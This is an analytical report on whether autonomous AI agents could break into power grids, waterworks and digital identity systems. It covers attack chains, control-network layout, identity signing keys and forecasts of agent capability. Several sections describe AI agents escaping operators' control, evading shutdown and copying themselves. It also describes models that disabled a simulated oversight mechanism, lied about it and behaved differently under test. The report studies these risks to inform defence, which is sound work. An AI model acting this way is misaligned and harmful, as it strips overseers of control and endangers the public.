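# How an AGI could find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure and digital identity systems on its own

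## What the scenario claims, and the systems it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Breaking into computers is intellectual work, and computers now run power grids, waterworks and the services that check who people are. In the scenario, an AGI looks for weaknesses in these systems without anyone directing it, changes its methods when a defence stops it, and does serious damage. It would act as an AI agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reading the results. Agents already exist, and one that was good at hacking would be dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else. Evidence from present models is therefore relevant to the scenario whether or not those models count as AGI.

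The worry is older than these models. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote up the results of a 2017 workshop at Oxford and looked about five years ahead. They argued that human attackers have to trade the number of victims against the effort spent on each, and that automation would ease this trade-off. They expected AI to speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities (flaws in software, configuration or procedure that let someone do what they have no permission to do) and the writing of exploits (working methods of using those flaws). They also foresaw hacking tools that pick targets, avoid detection and respond to a target's countermeasures, though they thought it might be some time before such tools outperformed people. They considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or subverts someone else's AI, to undermine another's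 security, and left unintended harm to the separate field of AI safety.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes beyond malicious users to include AI systems that slip from human control. With AI's help, malicious users could attack infrastructure that only states and highly skilled operatives could attack before. Humans could lose control gradually, as institutions hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. They could also lose it because someone deliberately releases a capable agent without safeguards, or by accident, when AI systems doing AI research advance faster than the precautions around them. The paper firmly states that attackers of infrastructure have the advantage, because operators leave software unpatched for years and an attacker has to find only one hole that the defenders missed. That conclusion is too quick, because one hole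 only gets an attacker in somewhere, and damaging a power grid takes much more. The claim that AI could do the rest is an argument from plausibility.

### A chain of claims

The scenario makes seven claims:

1. The system finds a weakness, such as a software flaw, a careless setting or a person it can deceive.
2. It gains entry by turning that weakness into access to a real machine.
3. It extends its access to other machines, and from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's.
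4. It adapts when something blocks it, instead of repeating itself or giving up.
5. It reaches a system that controls physical equipment or vouches for identities.
6. It causes serious harm there, for instance a long outage, wrecked equipment, injuries or large numbers of false identities.
7. It does all this without human direction.

Each of these can hold or fail on its own. An agent may find hundreds of flaws and turn none of them into an exploit. It may get into a network but fail to navigate it, or reach a controller but fail to identify what the machinery behind it does. A case is evidence only for the links in the chain that it tested. If testers give an agent a working password, for example, its later success doesn't show that it could have got in by itself.

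For a long time, the fourth claim was the weak one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. The report also estimated that the length of task agents can handle doubles about every seven months, so a finding like this goes out of date quickly.

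An attack that depends on every claim in the chain may be unlikely to succeed against any one target but likely to succeed against at least one of many. If, for illustration, each of the first six claims has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all six hold is about 26 per cent (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). But running an agent again costs little, and against ten targets with the same odds, the chance of at least one complete success is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95 per cent. That figure assumes the ten attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, because a defence that stops an agent at one waterworks will tend to stop copies of it at the next.

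### Three senses of autonomy

"Without human direction" can mean different things. In the mildest sense, a person names the target and the goal, starts the agent and gives no help during the task. Even this requires more autonomy than the arrangement that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described as dominant, in which people set the strategy, divided the operation into manageable pieces and intervened when the system made mistakes.

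In a stronger sense, acting "on its own" means that the agent decides whom to attack after someone gives it a broad aim, such as making money or spreading. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA), a proposed term for AI that runs whole cyber campaigns at the level of top criminal or state groups, would work without help whether a person or the agent chose the targets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the deliberate release of highly independent agents as a separate route to loss of control. It gives two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as examples, and takes them as evidence that existing agents can pursue goals with little supervision and earn cryptocurrency to pay their running costs.

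In the strongest sense of "on its own", nobody wanted an attack. The agent was given some other job, or a harmless hacking task, and broke into something anyway. This can happen without malice. A developer may reward a system for a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system pursues the stand-in, or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Similarly, an agent that has learned to finish jobs by any means could treat a login page as one more obstacle.

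An attack can be autonomous in one of these senses but not another. A criminal can order an attack that then runs without any help, and an agent can enter a stranger's network without being told to while its user is there answering its questions. Refusals, account bans and prosecution apply to people who order attacks, while attacks that nobody ordered call for better training, tighter permissions and human monitoring.

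### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and propensity is how often, and why, it uses that ability in ways people did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses this distinction for loss of control, because a system with every relevant ability would still pose no such danger if it never used those abilities against human intentions. Hacking tests almost always measure capability. If an agent breaks into a practice network when told to, the test shows that it can do so, but not whether it would do so unasked.

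Evidence on propensity is harder to obtain and interpret than evidence on capability. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. The experiment shows that such behaviour can occur, but because the instruction strongly encourages it, the result is much weaker evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test is not fully reassuring either, because some models can tell a test from real deployment and behave differently in each. Capability scores are too high if the answers were in the training data, and too low if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do.

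When a person orders an attack, the relevant propensity is the model's willingness to obey. Developers train their models to refuse such orders and screen for people who give them. But anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that developers cannot safeguard these models effectively in the same way. It also places them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If that gap persists, an ability that first appears in a closed model trained to refuse attacks will be available without those refusals within about a year.

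The risk also depends on opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect it: how critical the systems around it are, what channels it has to the outside world, and what actions it is authorized to take. A customer service chatbot scores low on all three. An agent that a utility has installed in its control room starts at the fifth link, with the first three already complete.

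### How an industrial plant is arranged

A waterworks has information technology (IT), the office computers that handle email, billing and payroll. It also has operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The OT that runs a whole plant or network is called an industrial control system. OT used to run on specialised hardware with its own protocols, almost entirely cut off from other systems. Companies then connected it to their business networks, partly so that staff and suppliers could work on it remotely, which removed much of that isolation.

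The standard layout restores barriers between the office network and the OT network. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a boundary zone between the two, with firewalls that keep traffic from passing straight from one to the other. The operators' screens and the engineers' workstations are behind this boundary. The programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are a layer below. These are small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers, mostly with no person involved. Firewalls should permit connections only between neighbouring layers, so that an office computer cannot connect directly to a controller. Some plants also fit a one-way gateway, which lets data out of the control network but not in.

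Many hazardous plants have another layer, the safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the control system so that the failure of one would not disable the other, but some newer designs let the two exchange data, which makes the separation less complete. NIST associates these systems chiefly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, so a small waterworks may not have one. The safe state is often a shutdown, which may prevent an explosion at a refinery but means an outage for a power company's customers, a harm that human attackers have already caused.

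Real networks fall short of the diagram. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies, warns that people bridge air gaps, misconfigure network divisions and set access rules that are too permissive. It also states that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. A controller on such a network tends to obey any machine that can reach it, even if the controller itself has no flaw, so its protection depends mostly on the network boundary.

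The intruder's remaining problem is mostly a lack of knowledge. Control networks use unusual and often proprietary protocols, and it takes a control engineer to predict what a command will do to a physical process. An intruder may be able to switch off a pump without knowing which pump matters. An AGI would by definition have that knowledge or be able to get it, while a present-day agent may not. Defenders have an advantage because OT traffic is repetitive, so a strange message ought to stand out. But CISA describes logging on these systems as often minimal, and defenders will notice the message only if it is recorded and someone looks.

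### Why old equipment stays unpatched

An office computer lasts three to five years and usually installs its own updates. NIST gives 10 to 15 years as the usual life of operational technology components, and whole systems can run for more than 20. Over that time, the maker may stop supporting the software or go out of business. When a patch exists, the maker and the operator both have to test it, because a bad update to a controller can halt production or endanger people. Restarting the machine may mean stopping the process, and operators plan those stoppages days or weeks ahead. Some plants must also revalidate the system after any change. A duplicate system to test patches on would help, but not every operator can afford one.

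Operators who cannot patch a weak device isolate it, watch it more closely or filter the traffic that reaches it. They can still patch the machines at the network boundary and those that handle remote access, and CISA advises patching these more often than the equipment inside.

This is the "patch lag" on which Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument that attackers have the advantage, and they are right about the facts. Much of the excitement about AI and hacking concerns zero-days, vulnerabilities that the maker does not yet know of and so has not fixed. An attacker may not need one to break into a plant with fifteen-year-old software, because flaws known for years are still open. An AI system that finds new flaws for the defenders will do such a plant little good until the next maintenance window.

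### How digital identity works

A digital identity begins with enrolment. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), an applicant gives a provider evidence of who they are. The provider checks the evidence, opens an account and ties the account to one or more credentials. A credential is anything that proves an identity to a computer, such as a password, key, certificate or login token.

Many services rely on an identity provider to check who a user is and vouch for them, instead of checking credentials themselves. The user proves to the identity provider that they hold the credential. The provider then sends the service a short statement that the user has logged in, which NIST calls an assertion, and the service opens the account based on that statement. One provider can vouch for its users to many separately run services, an arrangement NIST calls federation. This spares people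 dozens of passwords, but it also makes many services rely on the same provider.

The provider signs each statement so that the service can tell it from a forgery. It computes the signature with a signing key, which is a long secret number. The service holds a matching public key, which lets it check signatures but not make them. The service never sees the user's password, and in the simplest arrangement a valid signature is the only proof it gets.

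How much an attacker gains depends on where in this arrangement they break in. A stolen password opens one person's accounts, and a second check, such as a code on a phone, may still stop the thief. A fraudulent enrolment is harder to catch because the provider has issued a real account to the wrong person, and every later check will work as designed. Theft of the signing key is the worst case. The thief can sign a statement about any user, and every service that trusts the issuer will accept it unless the service makes further checks of its own. This bypasses the password and any second check, so users cannot protect themselves by being careful. The provider has to notice the theft, withdraw the key and make sure that every service stops accepting it.

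People did something close to this in 2023. A group associated with China got into Microsoft's email service using login tokens signed with a key that Microsoft had generated. The Cyber Safety Review Board examined the intrusion in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The intruders reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*.

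Intruders can also get into plants through identity systems. If a company uses the same accounts, or the same directory of accounts, for its office and control networks, an intruder who steals an administrator's credentials on the office network can use them on the control network. CISA advises operators to keep entirely separate identity systems for the two networks. It also tells them to keep emergency accounts that work when all other logins fail, because being locked out during an accident is also dangerous.

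## Two proposed models of a fully autonomous attacker

Two publications describe in detail an attacker that would satisfy every claim in the chain. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states will build one as a weapon and may lose control of it. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, March 2026) introduces the term HACCA, estimates when such a system could arrive and examines what it would need to keep running. Both teams reason from other people's experiments and past incidents and did not build or test an agent, so much of their case depends on whether those results fit together.

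### A weapon assembled from existing parts

Dubber and Lazar divide an attack into the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares a means of attack, delivers it, uses it to get in, secures lasting access, opens a channel for instructions and carries out the attack's goal. For each stage they cite AI tools already built or used. They conclude that specialised tools could complete every stage except the last with little or no help, and that the remaining problem was "systems integration rather than fundamental capability".

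A MAICA would have separate modules for tasks such as research, finding flaws and deceiving people, with a planning module in charge. In the paper's example, a state orders the system to disrupt another country's election and does nothing more. The planning module picks the electoral commission as the target, directs the other modules until it has access to the voter records, and erases them shortly before polling day.

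The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Some of it shows AI helping people rather than completing a stage itself. Chinese and Iranian hackers asked Google's Gemini model for advice on moving through networks, then applied the answers themselves. Other examples are research prototypes that do one job. Dubber and Lazar also leave out the stage that matters most for a power grid or a waterworks, when an intruder who already has access must work out how to cause harm. Their own example stops at an office database. They admit that a reliable planning module was possible but did not yet exist. Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still identified no reported attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

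Dubber and Lazar also argue that states have motives for wanting such systems. A government that can threaten a rival's electricity, fuel and water has leverage over it. A system that would retaliate on its own, even after an enemy had killed or cut off the country's leaders, might also deter attacks, which would appeal to countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push states into using these systems before fully testing them.

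Ee and colleagues are more doubtful about leverage, because a cyberweapon depends on secrecy and a state can hardly prove that its threat is real without helping the target defend itself. They expect autonomous agents to change this very little and to be more useful for spying and sabotage, which still gives states plenty of reason to build them. Neither team expects a ban to stop states from building them. Secrecy is again part of the problem, since a state that opened its cyberweapons to inspection would make them useless.

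### What counts as a HACCA

To count as a HACCA, a system must match ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend. This is the middle step of a five-step scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and covers criminal syndicates such as those behind large ransomware attacks. The report uses this step because operations of this size can do strategic damage and are no longer merely opportunistic. The boundary is loose, however, as *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article about the same report, sets the minimum at tens of hackers and at least $1 million.

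The report names five tactics that such a system, or the people running it, would have to manage:

- **Infrastructure:** obtaining and maintaining the computers on which the model runs.
- **Coordination, command and control:** dividing work among many copies of the agent and keeping them informed.
- **Compute and money:** acquiring processing power and the funds to pay for it.
- **Evasion of detection and shutdown:** staying unnoticed, and surviving attempts to switch the system off.
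- **Adaptation and improvement:** changing tools and methods when an obstacle appears, or becoming more capable over time.

The first four tactics concern keeping an operation going rather than breaking into systems, and an operator can do much of that work. A military unit, for example, can supply the computers, pay the bills and restart the agent after a failure. But every contact between operator and agent leaves traces that may reveal who is behind the attack, so operators have a reason to leave this work to the agent. They also have a reason to restrict adaptation. An agent that alters its own software during an operation may break that software and expose the campaign, so Ee and colleagues think some operators will forbid it.

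### Where the dates 2028 to 2030 come from

The forecast uses an AI agent's time horizon, a measure that the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs the agent on the same tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows from *a* to *b* in *D* × log₂(*b*/*a*) months.

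Ee and colleagues set the target at one month of skilled work, which they count as 192 hours, and extrapolate to it from two starting points. On software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025. Reaching 192 hours would take 4.9 doublings, or until the end of 2028 at seven months per doubling. On hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours from there would take 7.2 doublings, or until spring 2030 at eight months per doubling.

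The eight-month doubling time soon looked too long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. In the table, the starting length stays at 80 minutes in July 2025, and only the doubling time and the target change.

| Target | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (192 hours, 7.2 doublings) | 57 months: spring 2030 | 34 months: spring 2028 |
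| Six months of work (1,152 hours, 9.8 doublings) | 78 months: early 2032 | 46 months: spring 2029 |

The faster rate brings the one-month date forward by two years. It also makes the choice of target less important, because each extra doubling takes less time. However, the calculation mixes two different measures. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, under a cap on how much text they may process, while the 80-minute starting point is for tasks they complete 50 per cent of the time. Combining them assumes that both horizons lengthen at the same pace. That is reasonable, because AISI's earlier estimate was eight months at both levels, but nobody has confirmed it for the newer rate.

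Later models beat both trends. Two of them completed nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the set can no longer measure these models properly. Getting from 12 hours to 192 takes four more doublings, all beyond the range of the test, so the extrapolation could be wrong in either direction.

A more basic difficulty is that the forecast's target is lower than the definition requires. Ten people working for three months put in thirty person-months, and the forecast's target is one. Thirty is too strict, because copies of an agent can share work that people would do side by side, but an agent still has to keep track of a campaign that lasts several months. With a six-month target, the report's range would move to between 2030 and 2032. The report also points out that a HACCA needs all its skills to be good enough, so the date depends on the slowest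 skill to develop. Neither test suite measures how well an agent keeps an operation secret for months or responds to an opponent who is fighting back.

The dates also depend on how reliable the agent must be. If GPT-5.2 has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, its horizon drops from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes. Starting from the shorter horizon adds 2.8 doublings, or about 20 months at the report's seven-month rate. The reliability an attacker needs depends on the step. An agent that fails to write an exploit loses a little computing time and can try again, but a failed attempt to use the exploit on a guarded network may alert the defenders and end the operation. The dates are best read as a range for when month-long autonomous work might become possible, and are a much weaker guide to when a capable attacker will exist.

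### Whether the parts add up to a whole

Dubber and Lazar's argument holds only if success at the individual stages carries over to the whole attack. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains why it may not. METR's data fitted a simple model in which an agent has the same risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. GPT-5.2 would finish a 192-hour task about once in 630 million attempts.

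Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The newer analyses add a parameter, *k*, that describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The chance of success is then 2 to the power −(*t*/*h*)^*k*, where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's horizon. The risk is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is lower. Estimates of *k* for the best models range from 0.6 to 0.9. GPT-5.2's chance on the month-long task rises to about one in 1.9 million if *k* is 0.9, and to about one in 190 if *k* is 0.6. An attacker with hundreds of targets and cheap computing could accept odds of one in 190.

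Even this reading may be mistaken. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show how risk changes during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve as an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it works. METR's data show signs of such a mixture. When an agent attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if they had been independent. For an attacker, "one in 190" would then describe the share of targets that are easy enough, more than the chance of success in any one attempt. Repeating an attack on a difficult plant would achieve little, though an attack on an easy one might succeed the first time.

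Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard when it is part of a longer task. In four experiments with two open-weight models, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were unchanged. The exercises were artificial and did not involve hacking, but they give a reason to distrust scores from stages tested separately. For hacking itself, *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites CAIBench, a collection of security tests for AI, as evidence that performance on isolated tasks is a poor guide to end-to-end success.

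But Dubber and Lazar were right that some of the difficulty is ordinary engineering. Ee and colleagues cite an experiment in which small models with purpose-built supporting software were better at attacking networks of many machines than larger models without it. An agent that loses track of what it has done may benefit more from a better record-keeping system than from a better model.

Sceptics also doubt that an error-prone system can run a criminal business. According to The Hacker News' *Why AI does not need to be innovative* (2026), ransomware that garbled its encryption keys even 5 per cent of the time would ruin the whole operation. This objection is sound for extortion, since victims pay to get their data back, but not for sabotage, where the attacker wants the data to be unrecoverable. The same article argues that an intruder that does everything a thousand times is at a disadvantage,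 because it will eventually touch a decoy and be detected. This applies to sabotage too, at least where defenders have set decoys and watch them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists further advantages for defenders: they can observe their own networks, attackers have to get through every defence, and attacks take time. A fast agent weakens the last of these advantages most.

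In response to the charge of fragility, Dubber and Lazar argue that network traffic follows fixed rules, so a software agent has much less to interpret than a robot on a battlefield. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that copied themselves from machine to machine in 2017, caused more than $14 billion in damage though neither could adapt. But programs of that kind need an exceptionally powerful exploit, and Ee and colleagues say that these are becoming rare. The two outbreaks show that crude software can do enormous indiscriminate harm, but they are poor evidence that an AI could complete a long, selective campaign.

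Causing physical damage is even harder. Many plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that software cannot override. The makers of Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, reportedly had to experiment on real centrifuges first, which a software agent would struggle to do. Ee and colleagues therefore consider temporary disruption much more feasible than destruction, though they warn that engineers might need weeks to restore a badly disrupted plant.

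### From tool to threat actor

A HACCA is a tool as long as it does what its operators want, however little they supervise it. Ee and colleagues call it a threat actor once its operators have permanently lost the ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down. They describe three ways this could happen. The system may pursue a goal its operators didn't intend, an enemy may take it over, or several agents may interact in ways nobody foresaw. If an enemy takes it over, the system may still be under human control. The report illustrates the danger with a story set in 2029, in which an intelligence agency's prototype breaks out of its test environment and reappears months later as an unknown group attacking cloud companies.

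The paper nevertheless argues that lasting loss of control is unlikely with early systems. A runaway system would have to fund its own computing to keep running. It would have to hold on to its new aims, although the aims of an adaptable system may drift. It would also have to resist its developers, who know how it works and would try to regain control or use a built-in off switch, as well as other governments and companies trying to stop it. An early HACCA, only just capable of running a campaign, would probably fail at one of these. The argument weakens as the technology improves, and the paper warns that there may be little time between the first system that can support itself and the first that is hard to shut down.

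Such a system would be expensive to run. Ee and colleagues estimate that the first suitable model would need tens to hundreds of H100s, the Nvidia chips that data centres use to run AI, as well as tens to hundreds of rented virtual machines for the agents. At $2 an hour each, a hundred chips would cost $4,800 a day. At the upper end of the estimate, only well-resourced state groups could run the system at first. That barrier would not last, because the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. In the past, models running on a single gaming card have matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

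An agent could earn money through honest work, donations or crime, but it would have trouble spending it without a legal identity, because banks have to verify that a customer is a person or a registered company. In one evaluation, agents could rent computers through cloud providers' software but failed completely at the identity checks. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these obstacles. Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with an online following, became a millionaire on paper after promoting a digital coin. It was also performance art and benefited from novelty, and Ee and colleagues do not treat it as a repeatable way to make money. They regard laundering the proceeds as the main constraint on a criminal agent. Owning hardware would make a system harder to switch off, but people would have to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could steal the equipment or call the police.

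Dubber and Lazar are less reassured, because a weapon made of software can copy itself. A runaway drone needs fuel and ammunition, whereas an agent spread across many networks would survive the loss of any one machine, and defenders could never be sure that they had found every copy. The obvious objection is the size of the files, which is roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes for a large open-weight model, compared with about half a megabyte for the Stuxnet program. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have removed hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time. That is a fair reply about copying the files, but the copies also have to run, and splitting one model across distant machines makes it slow and dependent on unreliable connections. Dubber and Lazar accept this but call it an engineering problem that is easier to solve than controlling a superintelligence. Even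 so, it could take a long time to solve.

Ee and colleagues also describe an outcome between these positions, which they compare to "roaches of the internet". Rogue agents would persist on badly protected machines, and steady pressure from the authorities would keep their numbers down, much as it does with cybercriminals. A cheap way for models to keep learning after release could upset this balance, as could a government willing to shelter the agents. The agents probably could not afford to train a more capable successor from scratch, since a leading model costs $100 million to $1 billion. Ee and colleagues call the scenarios in which an AI bargains with governments highly speculative.

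All of these obstacles limit how long a runaway system could last, but they do much less to limit what it could do on its first day, when it would still be running on its operator's machines, at its operator's expense, and might already have access to a target. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raised the possibility that a state which had broken into systems critical to food and water supplies could accidentally cause an outage by losing control of an AI agent. The agent would not need to earn money or copy itself to cause such an outage.

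## Finding unknown flaws in software: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The first claim in the chain, that an AI system can find a weakness by itself, now has strong evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected defenders because it was so capable of attacking software. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra that summer for a similar reason, then released the model in September with restrictions. Both models found zero-days in widely used products. The danger to a waterworks depends on what an attacker can do with such a flaw and how soon the owner fixes it.

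### How a model looks for a flaw

A model searches for flaws much as a human researcher does. It reads the program's code, guesses where a mistake might be, runs the program to test the guess, and revises the guess based on the result. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes searches of this kind at Anthropic. The model worked on a copy of the program, with no internet connection, until it either reported a flaw or reported that it had found none. In almost every successful search, people gave no help after the initial request.

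This loop works best when a test can clearly confirm or rule out a flaw. Most of the flaws the team describes are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it. Standard testing tools detect these errors reliably, so the model can quickly check its guesses. After a search with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 bugs that Anthropic reported to the makers of the Firefox browser were real. A mistake in the rules about who may approve a payment is harder to confirm, because it doesn't crash the program and the model has to work out what the designers intended.

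A model can also look for flaws without the source code, by reconstructing how a finished program works. This is called reverse engineering, and it matters for industrial equipment, whose makers often keep their code private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on 262 finished programs, some of them firmware, the software built into a device. The developers wrote them privately, so a model could not have memorised the answers. With four attempts at each, Astra met every objective on 99.2 per cent of the programs, compared with 68.7 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

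Searching for unknown flaws with AI is cheap. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen flaws for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding it should include all the runs.

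### Why obscure software becomes worth searching

An attacker pays to find a flaw only once, however many machines have it. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), this is why attackers used to concentrate on widely used products. A search is worth paying for when *N* × *v* × *p* is greater than *C*, where *N* is the number of machines the attacker could reach, *v* is the value of breaking into one, *p* is the chance that the search produces something usable, and *C* is the cost of the search. Suppose 200 plants use a program, each plant is worth $1,000 to a criminal, and the search has a one in ten chance of success. The expected return is $20,000, which would cover an AI search costing $10,000 but not a team of experts charging $200,000.

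Zhuo and colleagues therefore expect attackers to turn to embedded systems and other barely maintained software, and to move from there into more sensitive systems. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, gave a US congressional subcommittee a similar warning. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes small operators in water, energy and healthcare as the most exposed, because their defences are thin and skilled attackers may not have thought them worth the effort before. Both warnings are forecasts based on economic reasoning, not on counts of attacks. If anything, Zhuo and colleagues were too cautious about the technology. They wrote in February 2026 that agents might not routinely discover zero-days, and within two months Mythos Preview was finding them routinely.

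Obscurity still gives industrial products some protection. Anyone can download open-source software and test thousands of guesses on it at once, but a model studying a controller may need the firmware, or the device itself, to test its guesses. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, had to set up racks of phones and routers that it could reset after every run. An attacker would need a similar setup for industrial hardware, which would take time and money.

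### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give this as a main reason for the model's limited release. In one experiment, Anthropic asked its models to write exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

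Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to find software flaws. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect the same result from a better programming model. Meserole points out that those improvements were on trend. A forecast from early 2025 put the best score on a standard programming test at 87 per cent by early 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93 per cent. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows an earlier rise, in which success on its hard tasks went from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60 per cent by late autumn.

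A steady trend can produce a sudden jump in exploits, because an exploit fails if any of its steps fails. A model that gets each step right half the time completes 0.4 per cent of eight-step exploits. At 85 per cent per step, it completes 27 per cent.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out who would get the model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

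Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

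Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real flaws, but only 62.4 per cent to be high or critical. Agreement was higher in an earlier check, where reviewers gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Totals that depend on the model's own ratings are therefore probably too high, though thousands of serious flaws would remain even after a large reduction.

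In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do and objects that Anthropic withheld the details. His claim about discovery has some support, since Carlini and colleagues themselves say that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The evidence that Mythos Preview is better at writing exploits is much stronger. On ExploitBench, a test that academics built from 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process in 21 cases, while the next best model did so in two. Anthropic has not yet released its full reports, but it has published digital fingerprints of its findings that outsiders can use to check the reports when it does.

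### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, with no human intervention.
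- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

A hardened system is one whose owner or maker has added protections and removed easy ways in. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, but initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

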